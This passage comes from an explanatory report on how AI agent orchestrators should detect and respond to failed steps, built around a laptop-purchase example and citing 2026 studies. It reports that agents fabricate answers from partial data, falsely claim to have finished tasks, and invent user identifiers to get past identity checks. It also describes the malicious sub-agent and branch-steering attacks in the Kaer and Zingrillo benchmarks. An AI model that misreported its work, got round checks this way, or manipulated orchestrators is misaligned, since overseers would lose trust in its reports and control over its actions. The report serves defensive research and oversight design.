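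GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models would probably do much better. But the danger remains at any error rate, because a checker enforcing the wrong contract gives just as clear a verdict as one enforcing the right contract. For routine purchases, the company could avoid most of the translation by having the manager fill in a form with fixed fields for the supplier, model, condition, price and date. The company would then have to accept a verdict of Indeterminate whenever something important didn't fit the form.

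A contract can also be too loose or too narrow. A loose one has the same weakness as a loose mandate for an agent at Sato's AUTONOMOUS level, while "order from A, or from B if A cancels" permits hardly any re-planning. The inclusion rule enforces either contract equally well, so it can't help the company choose between them. It also treats irreversible and reversible actions alike unless the contract distinguishes them. The company could permit any change to the installation schedule, restrict suppliers to a list and permit no advance payments, so that the orchestrator has the most freedom where mistakes are easiest to correct.

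### Blocking a bad plan doesn't produce a good one

An agent that receives Deny still needs a way to finish its task. Dantas and colleagues, who searched for studies in May 2026, found that almost no system supplies one. Most block the action or abort the task when they detect a violation. The exception is Agent-C, which replaces a forbidden action with a permitted one as the model writes it. With Agent-C, GPT-5 followed the rules in 100% of cases, up from 83.7%, and its task completion score rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. But Agent-C replaces only one action at a time, and the survey found no system that could respond to a violation by generating a longer section of a plan that met all the constraints.

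Scale is another obstacle. According to Dantas and colleagues, existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions. One tool checks workflows with up to 5,000 nodes in less than a second, but someone has to specify the whole workflow in advance, so it can't check a plan the agent writes halfway through the task. The laptop purchase would be small enough for either approach. A software project with hundreds of actions would be too large for the verified systems, and the workflow tool would suit it only if nothing unexpected happened.

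The survey also describes what can go wrong when a system only blocks unsafe actions. In one study of customer-service tasks, safeguards stopped up to 94% of the agents' unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Dantas and colleagues call this gap the "verifier tax". When blocked, the agents often looked for another unsafe route, such as inventing user identifiers to get past an identity check.

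The study used two fairly small open models and one benchmark, and Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the finding as very low. More capable agents may cope better with a refusal, but they may also be better at finding routes the safeguards don't cover. Dantas and colleagues hypothesize that models do badly after a refusal because they rarely encountered one in training. If so, repeated blocking would put them in situations even less like those they were trained on.

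Zhu and Wang's system, which appeared after the survey's search, makes progress on checking replacement plans. It can assess a whole plan, including the order of its actions and their combined effects. It doesn't write the plan, and their evaluation doesn't measure how well an agent would propose acceptable plans. Letting the planner consult the rules, as PRUDENTIA does, should help with that.

With a pre-declared fallback, the company can check the whole sequence against its contract in advance, while there is still time to revise the fallback if the verdict is Deny. If supplier A then cancels, the orchestrator doesn't have to invent a compliant plan under time pressure, and the checker only has to confirm that the fallback still fits.

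## Can an agent's report of failure be trusted?

A fallback starts when a step is judged to have failed, so whoever reports on that step can influence which plan is followed. Suppose one sub-agent in the laptop purchase deals with supplier A and updates the orchestrator on the order. The orchestrator may spend the company's money with supplier B if the sub-agent reports that A has cancelled, but will stay with A if it reports no problem.

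The sub-agent may raise a false alarm by mistake, for example if it reads a delayed shipment as cancelled. A Cruise robotaxi made a similar error in 2023, when it misjudged a collision and began the wrong fallback. Someone who wants the plan changed may also manipulate the report by taking over the sub-agent or sending it a forged notice. Or the order may fail silently, so the sub-agent reports success and the fallback never starts. Sato's draft protocol records a sub-agent's report of risk without checking it, so all three failures remain possible.

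### Do agents notice that a step has failed?

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) deliberately broke agents' tools and checked the agents' final answers against the correct ones. They tested four agents on 30 tasks involving files, databases and a web server, in 2,100 runs with nine kinds of fault. Depending on the model, 19% to 68% of runs still ended in the right answer, and 6% to 26% ended in a wrong answer stated as fact. In the rest, the agent admitted it had no result or gave no answer.

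The rate of false answers depended more on the kind of fault than on the model. When the operating system refused access to a file, the agents gave a false answer in 15% of runs and admitted failure in 78%. When a tool returned only part of the data and no error, they gave a false answer in 38% of runs. One agent received half of a sales table, added it up and reported revenue of $32,000, when the correct figure was $48,750. Telling the agents never to invent values reduced false answers overall, but not for partial data, because an agent that hasn't detected the gap doesn't treat its answer as invented.

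Agents report failure most reliably when there is an error message, which ordinary software could detect without them. Even their honest reports of failure were sometimes wrong. Kaynar and colleagues gave every task another route to the answer, so an agent that called the data unavailable had sometimes failed to find that route.

Agents also start work they can't finish. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, took 1,036 tasks, removed the tools that every successful attempt had used, and asked nine models to judge whether each task was still possible. GPT-5.5 wrongly went ahead in 23.5% of cases, and the smallest model in 73.9%. Splitting the work between a planner and an executor reduced the average rate from 54.6% to 17.5%. *CURA* (2026) describes a gate that refused 20 of 27 impossible computer tasks without refusing any possible one. The agent attempted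 the other seven and falsely claimed to have finished each of them.

These are test tasks, but reports from real work have similar problems. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from developers' sessions with the agents' own records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37%). An unsupported claim may still be true, so the 37% isn't the share of tasks that failed. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents withdrew after a user challenged them, 69% overstated success.

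Most of this evidence concerns failures that agents missed. The gate in *CURA* raised no false alarms, but it judged each task before work began, so we can't tell from it how often an honest agent wrongly reports a failure partway through. Even so, a company that waits for its agents to report failure will probably start some fallbacks too late or not at all.

### How Kaer limits what a failure report can do

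Mallick and colleagues at Northeastern University published Kaer in November 2026 to deal with manipulated reports. Most orchestrators read a sub-agent's own explanation of what went wrong, and a malicious sub-agent can put instructions in that explanation. Kaer treats every sub-agent as a possible attacker and keeps its text away from the model that writes the plan. It works as follows:

1. The user lists the capabilities that the task may use, which Kaer calls the task policy. A registry records what each sub-agent can do and which other sub-agents may receive its output.
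2. A language model, the planner, writes a small initial plan. The orchestrator accepts it only if each sub-agent has the capabilities assigned to it, the task policy permits them, outputs go only to permitted recipients, and a later step uses every output except the last.
3. The sub-agents work one at a time. A gateway outside them blocks any call to a tool that the current step doesn't include.
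4. A sub-agent ends its step by reporting success with an output, or failure with one or more of 13 fixed categories. The gateway adds a category itself when it refuses a call, when a tool fails, or when the sub-agent doesn't answer in time.
5. After a failure, the planner receives the categories, each with suggested repairs. It also has the user's task, the current plan and the earlier repairs, but nothing that a sub-agent wrote.
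6. The planner proposes a repair using seven operations. It can run a step again, change its instruction, change its capabilities, give it to another sub-agent, add a step, remove a step, or change which earlier outputs a step receives. It can't alter completed steps.
7. The orchestrator applies the repair to a copy of the plan and repeats the checks it made on the initial plan. If the repair needs a capability outside the task policy, the user has to authorise it. If the user refuses, the orchestrator rejects the repair and bars the planner from proposing it again for the same failure.
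8. Each failure that leads to a repair request uses up part of a fixed repair budget. When the budget runs out, the task ends without a result.

A sub-agent can name several categories in one report. One of the 13 categories means that the sub-agent sent no report, so the other 12 allow 2¹² − 1 = 4,095 different failure reports. None of them can contain a bank account, a web address or the name of supplier C. A compromised sub-agent in the laptop purchase couldn't write "A has cancelled, so order from C today". It could pick the category for an incorrect instruction, and the planner would decide how to respond.

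The planner also loses true information this way. No category means "the supplier has cancelled", and a sub-agent can't pass on A's new delivery date.

Mallick and colleagues don't sort the categories by who could confirm them, but their definitions allow a rough grouping.

| Failure the sub-agent can report | How to confirm it without the sub-agent |
|---|---|
| A tool failed temporarily, a tool refused access, or no report arrived in time | The gateway can usually observe it |
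| A capability or an input is missing, or the time or call limit ran out | Compare the report with the orchestrator's records |
| The instruction is ambiguous or wrong, the constraints are impossible, a needed value is absent from the input, the information can't be found, an earlier result is wrong, or the result lacks confirmation | Someone has to check or repeat the work |

Seven of the 13 categories are in the last row. For those, Kaer controls the form of the report but has no evidence for its content beyond what the sub-agent says.

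### Kaer against malicious sub-agents

Mallick and colleagues wrote a benchmark called Cintra to test Kaer. It has 14 simulated tasks and 14 attacker objectives. Each task has an obstacle that appears only during the work, such as data in an unknown format or a website that limits requests. The objectives include leaking files, damaging a database and ending the task early. In every attack, the malicious sub-agent is the one that reads files. The tasks and objectives form 164 workable pairs. Each pair was run five times, giving 820 attack trials for each combination of system and model. Five runs of each task without an attacker added 70 trials.

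They compared Kaer with two other systems. Magentic-One, the research system behind Microsoft's Magentic orchestrator, reads every reply and changes its plan without security checks. ControlValve, by Jha and colleagues, decides before the work starts which sub-agents may act in which order, and restricts the instructions they may receive. Each cell below gives the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking, followed by the share of attacks blocked.

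| System | gpt-5.6-sol | gpt-5.6-terra | deepseek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaer | 64.3%, 92.3% | 65.7%, 88.0% | 41.4%, 79.9% |
| Kaer with free-text failure reports | 74.3%, 75.7% | 60.0%, 76.3% | 51.4%, 72.3% |
| ControlValve | 54.3%, 69.8% | 34.3%, 80.4% | 54.3%, 78.7% |
| ControlValve without the rules | 75.7%, 42.2% | 68.6%, 59.1% | 55.7%, 60.2% |
| Magentic-One | 91.4%, 35.0% | 78.6%, 47.8% | 84.3%, 50.1% |

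Kaer blocked the most attacks with all three models. With the two GPT models, it also completed more tasks than ControlValve, though fewer than Magentic-One. With deepseek-v4-pro, it completed the fewest tasks of any system and blocked only slightly more attacks than ControlValve.

The version with free-text reports is the most informative comparison, because it differs from Kaer only in what the planner reads after a failure. On gpt-5.6-sol, free text raised the number of successful attacks from 63 to 199 and task completion by ten percentage points. Kaer mostly failed on tasks where the planner needed a fact that a sub-agent had discovered, such as where some data was stored. But on gpt-5.6-terra, Kaer completed slightly more tasks with its fixed categories than with free text, so the effect of the categories on task completion varies by model.

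The same team designed the system, the tasks and the attacks, and other attackers may find more effective attacks. An attack also counts as blocked in the security score whether or not the user's task gets done, which favours systems that give up easily.

Some false reports still worked. One objective was to get a step reassigned to a sub-agent of the attacker's choice. The malicious sub-agent could falsely report that it lacked a capability, so the planner would look for another sub-agent that had it. On gpt-5.6-sol, this objective succeeded in 23% of trials against Kaer, compared with 54% when the planner read free text. An attacker who knows the suggested repairs could also choose categories that tend to produce a repair useful to the attack. The policies and the repair budget limit what the attacker can gain, but don't prevent the attempt.

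### The price of fixing the alternatives in advance

ControlValve settles its options before it starts, so it rejects sub-agents and instructions whose need becomes apparent only during the work, even when they are legitimate. On tasks whose requirements were unknown at the start, it completed 44% of trials with gpt-5.6-sol and 28% with gpt-5.6-terra. Removing its rules raised these figures to 60% and 56%, but let through many more attacks.

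A more permissive policy could list every sub-agent that might fail and everything that might replace it. Mallick and colleagues argue that such a policy would allow so much that it would no longer restrict an attacker. Writing a new policy after each failure doesn't help either if the policy depends on what the sub-agents say, because a malicious sub-agent could then influence its own restrictions.

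Plans that cover every contingency also get very long. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had a model write a plan for a computer task, including all its fallbacks, before seeing the screen. The plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with four in an earlier benchmark where agents used a small set of well-defined tools. Roughly half of each plan was fallbacks that never ran. Of the tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do while watching the screen, the system completed 28% on the first attempt and 57% when given five attempts.

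Newer models still complete fewer tasks when they have to plan without seeing the screen. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) report that Sonnet 5 completed 39% of 361 tasks this way, compared with 51% when it could react to the screen.

A computer screen can change in far more ways than a laptop order can. The company can reasonably name a fallback for a cancellation, which is easy to foresee, and leave more unusual failures to a repair or a person. Writing a fallback for every failure would take more work and give less protection.

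Approving a fallback in advance doesn't protect the company from a false report that the condition for using it has been met. In an attack that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering, the attacker adds no instructions but falsifies the information that determines which approved branch the agent takes. Zingrillo and colleagues found that 89.5% of such attacks succeeded against a system that relied on advance planning alone. They then set limits in advance on where each branch could send requests, which tools it could use and which values it could enter, and enforced those limits outside the model. After that, no attack in their benchmark succeeded, and the system completed 97% as many tasks as the original.

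These limits cap the damage a false report can do, but they don't make the condition true. An attacker can still trigger a branch if the resulting action stays within the branch's limits. Someone who forged a cancellation notice could make the orchestrator order from B, which would still leave the company with 80 laptops, but couldn't make it pay the money into a different account.

### When a failed step reports success

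Kaer re-plans only when a step fails. If a sub-agent does nothing and answers "Done", Kaer accepts the empty result and moves on. On gpt-5.6-sol, this kind of false report succeeded in 34% of trials, compared with 17% for ControlValve and none for Magentic-One, whose orchestrator reads every reply. Keeping sub-agents' text away from the planner protects it from hidden instructions, but also lets empty answers go undetected.

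Honest sub-agents cause the same trouble. In about a third of Kaer's failed runs on deepseek-v4-pro without an attacker, every step had reported success.

Mallick and colleagues therefore added an output check, in which a language model reads each successful result and decides whether it satisfies the instruction. If it doesn't, the model assigns one or more of the 13 categories and the planner starts a repair. A sub-agent might manipulate the model into accepting bad work, but Kaer would then be no worse off than without the check. With the check, the share of attacks blocked rose from 86.6% to 96.8% on gpt-5.6-sol and from 87.0% to 96.8% on gpt-5.6-terra. On deepseek-v4-pro, Kaer also completed 38 of the 70 ordinary trials, up from 29.

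The security figures come only from trials in which the attacker always reported success, and skipped work is fairly easy to spot, but failed work that looks plausible is harder to detect. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations in which the database showed what had really happened. Agents claimed success in 45% of the airline tasks they failed and 48% of the retail tasks they failed. Five models then tried to tell these false successes from real ones. Given one of each, the best model would have rated the false one as more suspicious only 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models tended to treat a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had finished the task.

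Those judges were models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and better ones now exist. Yang and colleagues built a detector, based on GPT-6 Astra, that compares each claim in a report with the agent's records, using a list of common kinds of false claim. It scored 93% on a measure that balances missed problems against false accusations, about 13 points more than the same model scored with a one-line request. So a strong model with good instructions can catch many false reports. Such a model can't catch an error that is already in the records, such as a truncated table that the agent summarised faithfully.

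Deng (2026), in *Goal-Autopilot*, doesn't rely on anyone's reading of the result. Before work starts, a language model turns the goal into a series of states, each with a test that software can run. The system, called Autopilot, may declare success only after the tests have run and passed. Deng proves that a declared success is then a real one, provided that no test passes wrongly, that the agent can't get around the tests, and that the tests together cover the goal. If *g*₁ to *gₙ* are the tested conditions and *G* is the goal, the last assumption is

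(*g*₁ ∧ *g*₂ ∧ … ∧ *gₙ*) ⇒ *G*.

That assumption is the hardest to guarantee, because a model writes the tests. In an early trial, a weak model wrote only one test for a requirement to reject five kinds of unsafe file path, and the agent passed it with a one-line check.

Autopilot falsely claimed success in 0.95% of 1,050 runs. Reflexion, in which an agent reviews its own attempts, did so in 8.10%, and StateFlow, which is structured like Autopilot but doesn't require tests, in 25.05%. Autopilot's rate was low largely because it often did no work. It solved none of the real software problems in its 750 runs on them, and 93.3% of all its honest stops came from an audit that rejected the plan before work began. On easier tasks, its rate of false claims was not significantly lower than the others'.

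A system that rarely starts a task has few chances to make a false claim, so a fairer measure is the share of its success claims that were false. That share was about 11% for Autopilot and nearly half for each of the other two systems. Autopilot's rate is still a large improvement, but one false claim in nine is too many for a purchase that nobody checks afterwards.

Making agents test their work before claiming success doesn't have to lower their success rate. In *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), when agents producing computer-aided designs had to measure a design before calling it done, silent failures fell from 22 to 5 of 156 attempts. The success rate rose from 64% to 78%, because an agent that finds its own mistake can still fix it.

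### Which activation conditions need an outside check?

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) points out that anyone who calls an agent can observe a crash or a timeout directly, but current protocols don't let them detect a confident wrong answer. Software outside the agent should therefore check conditions such as "the server has not responded for ten minutes", since the agent's opinion adds no information about them.

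A reported failure justifies only a fallback that addresses that failure. If an agent has ordered from supplier A and A's website doesn't respond, A's van may still be on its way. The agent then has good reason to retry its request, but little reason to order from supplier B.

Outside systems make mistakes too. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent slightly wrong requests to 15 public research databases. Eleven returned a wrong or incomplete result without an error for at least one request, including one count that was 691 times too large. This usually happened because the database had ignored part of the request.

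Dip and colleagues catch many of these errors by asking extra questions whose answers have to agree. If *N* is the number of records a database returns, *F* is a set of filters and *C* is one more condition, then

*N*(*F* and *C*) + *N*(*F* and not *C*) = *N*(*F*).

Suppose B's catalogue lists 500 laptops, of which 60 have enough memory for the company's software. If the catalogue ignores the memory filter, it reports 500 suitable laptops. A second search, for unsuitable laptops, returns 440, or 500 if the catalogue ignores the filter again. Either way, the two counts add up to more than the 500 laptops listed, so the orchestrator shouldn't rely on the stock figure. This test can't detect a fault that leaves the two counts adding up to 500.

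How the software responds to a failed check matters as much as the check itself. Without a check, seven models gave wrong answers in 74.0% of runs with a hidden fault. They still gave wrong answers in 70.1% of runs when the software warned them that a result had failed the check, but in only 1.7% when it withheld the result. Withholding the result mostly left the question unanswered, which is the right outcome if the next step is to ask a person. For the laptop purchase, a failed check on A's cancellation should therefore block the order from B. Adding a warning to what the orchestrator reads would probably achieve little.

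The company should insist on outside evidence of a failure when the fallback spends money, releases data or is hard to undo, or when the sub-agent reporting the failure could gain from the switch. It doesn't need that evidence when a false report would do little harm. For example, if a sub-agent wrongly reports that a price list failed to download, the second download takes only a few seconds.

| Proposed condition | Evidence from outside the agent | What it should allow |
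|---|---|---|
| A's website doesn't respond | The gateway's record of the request | A retry |
| A has cancelled | A's notice, confirmed through contact details the company already had | The order from B, if the other conditions hold |
| A's delivery is late | The delivery record and the calendar | A question to A or to the purchasing manager |
| A seems unreliable | None | A question to the manager |

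The company's grant requires A's written notice and a closed order in the purchasing system. If the sub-agent that reads A's messages can also close the order, a single forged message could satisfy both requirements. Only a person, or a process that has confirmed the notice with A, should be able to close the order. Zingrillo and colleagues apply a similar rule to values that matter for security, which may come only from the user or from a source that the plan authorises.

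None of this helps if no report arrives. The company also needs checks that don't depend on a report, such as comparing the order with A's own records a week before the deadline and counting the boxes on delivery. Automated tests may not be enough. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, describes a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs and had 4,286 software tests. People found roughly 70% of its silent failures by looking at its output, and the tests had kept passing during most of them.

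## When should the agent repair, start over, or stop and ask?

Once the company has good evidence that supplier A has cancelled, the orchestrator orders from supplier B if that order meets every condition in the grant. If B is sold out or the order from B also fails, the orchestrator has to decide whether to repair the plan, make a new one, or ask the purchasing manager.

### A threshold for the damage

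Tewari derives a rule for this choice from a mathematical model. The author works at Omega Venture Partners, a firm that invests in AI, and may hold investments that the subject affects. A separate program checked the results on thousands of random cases and found no violations. This shows that the results follow from the model's assumptions, but nobody has tested them on working agents.

The model depends on the depth of the damage, *d*, which is the share of the remaining steps that the agent has to recheck. Suppose *n* steps remain and *V* is the value of completing the best plan still available. The three options are then worth:

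- **Repair:** V − Δ(d) − c_R(d) − σ n δ_R(d)
- **New plan:** V − c_P − σ n δ_P
- **Outside option:** W

Here c_R and c_P measure the effort of working out the repair and the new plan. Δ(d) is the quality lost by repairing, since a repaired plan is usually worse than the best new one. δ_R and δ_P measure how much the repair and the new plan change the old plan, per remaining step. σ is the penalty for each unit of change, which represents the trouble caused to people who approved the old plan or rely on it. W covers everything else the agent could do, and in what follows it is the value of asking a person.

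Repair becomes less valuable as the damage gets deeper, while the values of starting over and of stopping to ask stay the same. The agent should therefore repair damage up to some threshold of depth, and beyond it either start over or ask, whichever has the higher value.

Suppose ten steps remain, V is 100 and σ is 1. Working out a new plan subtracts 10 from the value, and the new plan has a δ_P of 0.8. A repair subtracts 8*d*, plus another 30*d* for lost quality, and has a δ_R of 0.4*d*. The new plan is then worth 100 − 10 − 8 = 82, and the repair is worth 100 − 30*d* − 8*d* − 4*d* = 100 − 42*d*.

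| Value of asking | Below the threshold | Above the threshold | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Repair | Write a new plan | *d* = 0.43 |
| 85 | Repair | Ask a person | *d* = 0.36 |

Asking might be worth 85 if the manager usually answers within an hour, and 60 if the manager is away until Monday.

The shape of the plan also affects whether the agent should repair or ask. If the ten steps form a single chain and each is equally likely to break, one broken step damages 5.5 steps on average, so *d* is 0.55. In two parallel chains of five steps, it damages three on average, so *d* is 0.3. When asking is worth 85, the agent should therefore ask a person about the average break in the single chain and repair the average break in the parallel plan. For individual breaks, it should repair any of the last three steps in the single chain and ask about the other seven. In the parallel plan, it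 should repair six of the ten steps and ask about the other four.

These figures assume that the agent learns of a break before reaching the broken step. If it finds out only when it gets there, all the remaining steps in a single chain depend on the broken one, so *d* is 1, as when A cancels the laptop order. But if B supplies the same model, only one of the four remaining steps changes, so *d* is 0.25, which is shallow enough to repair in either row of the table.

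### What the price on changes does

If σ is zero, the new plan in the example is worth 90 and the threshold for starting over drops from 0.43 to 0.26. If planning also uses no resources, the new plan is worth 100 and the agent should start over after any damage at all. Tewari concludes that as planning takes fewer resources, only the penalty on changes gives an agent a reason to keep its plan. Language models already write plans with few resources, so a company that wants its agent to keep the approved plan has to set this penalty deliberately.

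A higher σ can also make asking better than starting a new plan. At σ = 4, the new plan is worth 58, slightly less than asking a manager who is away until Monday. The agent should then repair up to a depth of 0.74 and ask beyond that.

Some companies have to review every revised plan, however small the revision. If each review lowers a plan's value by 5, the repair and the new plan lose the same amount, so the threshold between them stays at 0.43. But if asking is worth 85, the agent should start asking at a depth of 0.24 instead of 0.36.

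The value of asking, W, is harder to set than the example suggests. Suppose the grant doesn't allow a new plan, and the company has set W at 60. The agent would keep repairing until the depth reached 0.95, even though a new plan would be worth 82. W is too low, because the manager could approve the new plan. If asking reduces that value by 5, W should be at least 77, and the agent should stop repairing at a depth of 0.55. The model also applies the same penalty to every changed step, a weakness it shares with plan distance. The model can help an agent choose among the moves its grant allows, but it can't replace the grant.

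The agent may not know how deep the damage is. In the example with W at 60, suppose the depth is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6. Repairing without checking is worth 83.2 on average. If the agent checks first, it can repair at 0.2 and start over at 0.6, which is worth 86.8 on average. Checking is therefore worthwhile if it reduces the value by less than 3.6. If the depth were either 0.5 or 0.9, the agent should start over in both cases, so checking would add no value.

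### Cancelled flights

*Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of revising a trip plan after a flight, hotel or attraction became unavailable. The first system replanned the whole trip using a language model and a mathematical solver. The second, IPyHOPPER, repaired the affected part of the plan without a language model and widened the repair if that didn't work. In the third, a language model made individual edits.

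When one item in an itinerary was cancelled, the best version of full re-planning handled 485 of 500 cases correctly, and the repair method, IPyHOPPER, handled 484. Re-planning changed 6.6 parts of the itinerary on average, while repair changed one. When two or three items were cancelled at once, re-planning succeeded in 186 of 200 cases and repair in 178. Re-planning made about nine changes in these cases, compared with two for repair.

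This roughly fits the threshold model. When both methods succeed equally often, any penalty for changes favours repair, and re-planning does relatively better as the damage gets deeper. But Tewari placed these results on a diagram of the model by hand and didn't estimate any of its quantities from them. Re-planning's lead of eight cases is also fragile. IPyHOPPER failed 12 of the 200 cases because it ran out of time, so a longer limit might have closed the gap. IPyHOPPER also beat re-planning when either of two other language models processed the traveller's request. Yuan and colleagues note that the systems differed in more than how much they revised, and that the groups of multiple cancellations were not matched for difficulty.

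In 125 of the 500 single cases, no valid trip remained because the traveller's required hotel was unavailable, and the correct response was to say so. IPyHOPPER detected this in all 125 cases, while the weakest re-planning version did so in 68% of them and the weakest editing version in 48%. An agent that misses such a conflict has no basis for asking the traveller to change the requirements.

### More freedom to revise can hurt

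In the threshold model, an extra option can't make the agent worse off because the agent always picks the best one, but real agents sometimes pick badly. In *ControlScope*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) paused agents while the agents were running programs they had written, and a reviewing model decided what to do next. The reviewer had one of three levels of freedom. At the first level, it could only let the program continue. At the second, it could also edit the data in the next tool call, and at the third, it could also replace the rest of the program.

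On 20 file-handling tasks, an agent that continued its program unchanged completed 13. It completed 15 or 16 with a reviewer that reasoned at length and could replace the program, but between 10 and 13 with a quick reviewer that had the same freedom. On 585 tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, the agent completed 414, 413 and 416 tasks under the three levels of freedom, even though the widest level came with extra tool calls.

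Part of the problem was that agents abandoned repairs that would have worked. In two failed runs of one file-sorting task, the reviewer replaced the program 71 times and 62 times. Ning and colleagues tested each replacement separately, letting it run without interruption, and 49 of the 71 and 46 of the 62 reached the goal.

Having the agent revise its plan once and then leave it alone didn't help either. Among 23 runs with at least one replacement, keeping only the first revision reduced successes from 14 to 11. In another test, protecting each replacement from review for five tool calls cut the model's output by 19%, but the agent completed 13 of 20 tasks, compared with 14 without protection. A limit on revisions may still be useful for oversight, but these results give no reason to expect it to improve the agent's work.

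### Low confidence is a poor reason to ask

Few companies could estimate every quantity in the threshold model, so most practical rules use simpler signals. A typical rule, from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is that the agent should escalate if its chance of success is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the cost exceeds its budget.

When an agent is likely to fail, a person may not be able to help either. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, returned agents to the same point in simulated household tasks and tried three options: continuing, handing over to an expert, and quitting. When the predicted risk of failure was above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting was best in 48%, often because the task could no longer be rescued. In one test, better calibration reduced the error in the agents' confidence scores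 from 0.463 to 0.006 but didn't improve the decisions, because it left the cases ranked in the same order.

Zhang and colleagues then trained a controller on what happened after the expert took over. On 300 new tasks, it handed over 35% and succeeded on 45%. A controller that relied on the risk of failure handed over 48% and succeeded on 37%. The expert in this test was GPT-5.4, not a person, and the gains were small on two sets of reasoning problems. Still, the comparison they recommend is also right for a purchasing manager. The orchestrator should ask when the likely improvement in the outcome outweighs the burden of asking.

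A manager also has authority that a stronger model lacks. If no supplier can deliver 40 laptops on time, the task would count as lost in the experiment and quitting would be worth zero, but a manager could accept a later date or borrow machines from another office. The orchestrator should therefore ask about a hopeless goal even when nobody could rescue the original plan.

### How much could a mistake cost?

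DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a threshold that takes the possible loss into account. If asking costs *a* and a mistake costs *m*, the agent should ask when its chance of being right is below

1 − *a*/*m*.

Suppose answering a question takes up 5,000 yen worth of the manager's time. If a wrong order would cost 100,000 yen, the orchestrator should ask unless it is at least 95% sure the order is right. If a wrong order would cost 1,000,000 yen, that threshold rises to 99.5%.

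This formula assumes that the person always answers correctly. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) studies a weaker model that can hand its work to a stronger one, which may also be wrong. When the weaker model has finished its work and is deciding whether to submit it, the threshold is *q* − *a*/*m*, where *q* is the stronger model's chance of being right. The same formula works when the agent asks a person. If too many requests have tired the manager and lowered *q* to 0.9, the threshold for the 100,000-yen mistake falls from 95% to 85%.

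Language models don't reliably apply such thresholds by themselves. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight models predict human decisions, such as whether a lender would approve a loan, and then choose whether to act or ask. GPT-5-mini switched from mostly asking to mostly acting at an accuracy of about 53%, while four other models did so only above 90%. The models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition.

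Telling the model how bad a mistake was didn't always help much. When the researchers told Qwen3.5-9B that a mistake was four times as bad as asking, its share of correct choices rose only from 62.0% to 63.9%. It reached 78.8% when the model also reasoned at length. Newer models probably do better, but a spending limit doesn't require the agent to estimate its confidence, because ordinary software can check whether an order exceeds 2,000,000 yen.

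### Actions that nobody can undo

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, grade agents' actions by reversibility, separately from their severity and the agent's confidence, because the size of a mistake doesn't determine how hard it is to correct. Their scale has five levels, and by default their system asks a person before any action in the three least reversible levels. It treats unrecognised tools as irreversible.

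Under their definition, exact restoration requires a complete record of the earlier state. Whoever restores it must already be able to do so without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. An order to B fails the last requirement as soon as B receives it. B may let the customer cancel for free, but this compensates for the order without fully undoing it, since B may already have turned another customer away.

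Even with a saved copy, an agent may not be able to start over safely. In one experiment, restoring a file to its earlier state erased changes that someone else had made in the meantime.

An agent that uses reversibility as its only test for when to ask will ask often. On 1,209 recorded runs without an attack, Waghmare and Sufi's system would have asked 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. Asking before every action that changes something would have produced 1,895 questions. The system did better than this simple rule on 29 runs in which an attack succeeded and they could identify the harmful action. It would have asked before that action in all 29 runs, compared with 18 under the simple rule. All of the difference came from treating visits to web pages as possible leaks.

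The grades are also open to dispute. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them with the help of an AI model, only 75 of the new grades matched the originals, and 67 were stricter. A company could reduce the number of questions by having the agent ask only when an action is both hard to undo and harmful to get wrong. For example, the agent can't unsend a thank-you note to a supplier, but a mistake in it would do little harm, so the manager doesn't need to approve it.

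*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends more evidence and review before actions that are harder to repair. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) adds that an early irreversible action limits every later correction, which is a reason to put such actions as late in a plan as possible.

Sometimes the agent can get the missing evidence by itself. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an agent should act only after dealing with each assumption behind the action, by checking that it is true, asking the user, or disclosing its doubt while someone can still undo the action. In the paper's tests, a user asked for an irreversible action, such as cancelling a named customer's reservation. The search results showed one matching record but gave the total as two. As a group, 36 earlier agents went ahead in 54% of runs. The newest Claude and GPT models looked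 up the other record and never went ahead.

But when the search returned only one record and gave no sign of a second, even the newest models acted in at least 93% of runs. If the purchasing system has two accounts for supplier B but shows the orchestrator only the old one, a more capable orchestrator may make the same mistake.

Zhao and colleagues also gave 13 of the earlier agents a way to undo the action. Some became more willing to act, but most of the agents that acted told the user about the doubt in no more than half of the runs where they acted. A company that relies on telling the manager afterwards should have its software, not the agent, send the notice.

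### Unfamiliar and repeated failures

An agent's confidence is least informative when the agent meets a kind of failure it hasn't seen before. In *Assured Autonomy*, Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025) argue that average performance is a poor guide to performance in rare or changed conditions. They would extend an agent's autonomy only where each safety requirement has a measurable signal, an action chosen in advance and a named person responsible for escalation. Their article is conceptual and doesn't test a way to measure how novel a failure is.

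For the laptops, the default of asking about anything the grant doesn't cover may be enough. If B accepted the order and then went bankrupt, the orchestrator would ask, even if supplier C seemed the obvious replacement. It will ask some unnecessary questions at first, but the company can add a condition to the grant for any failure that keeps recurring.

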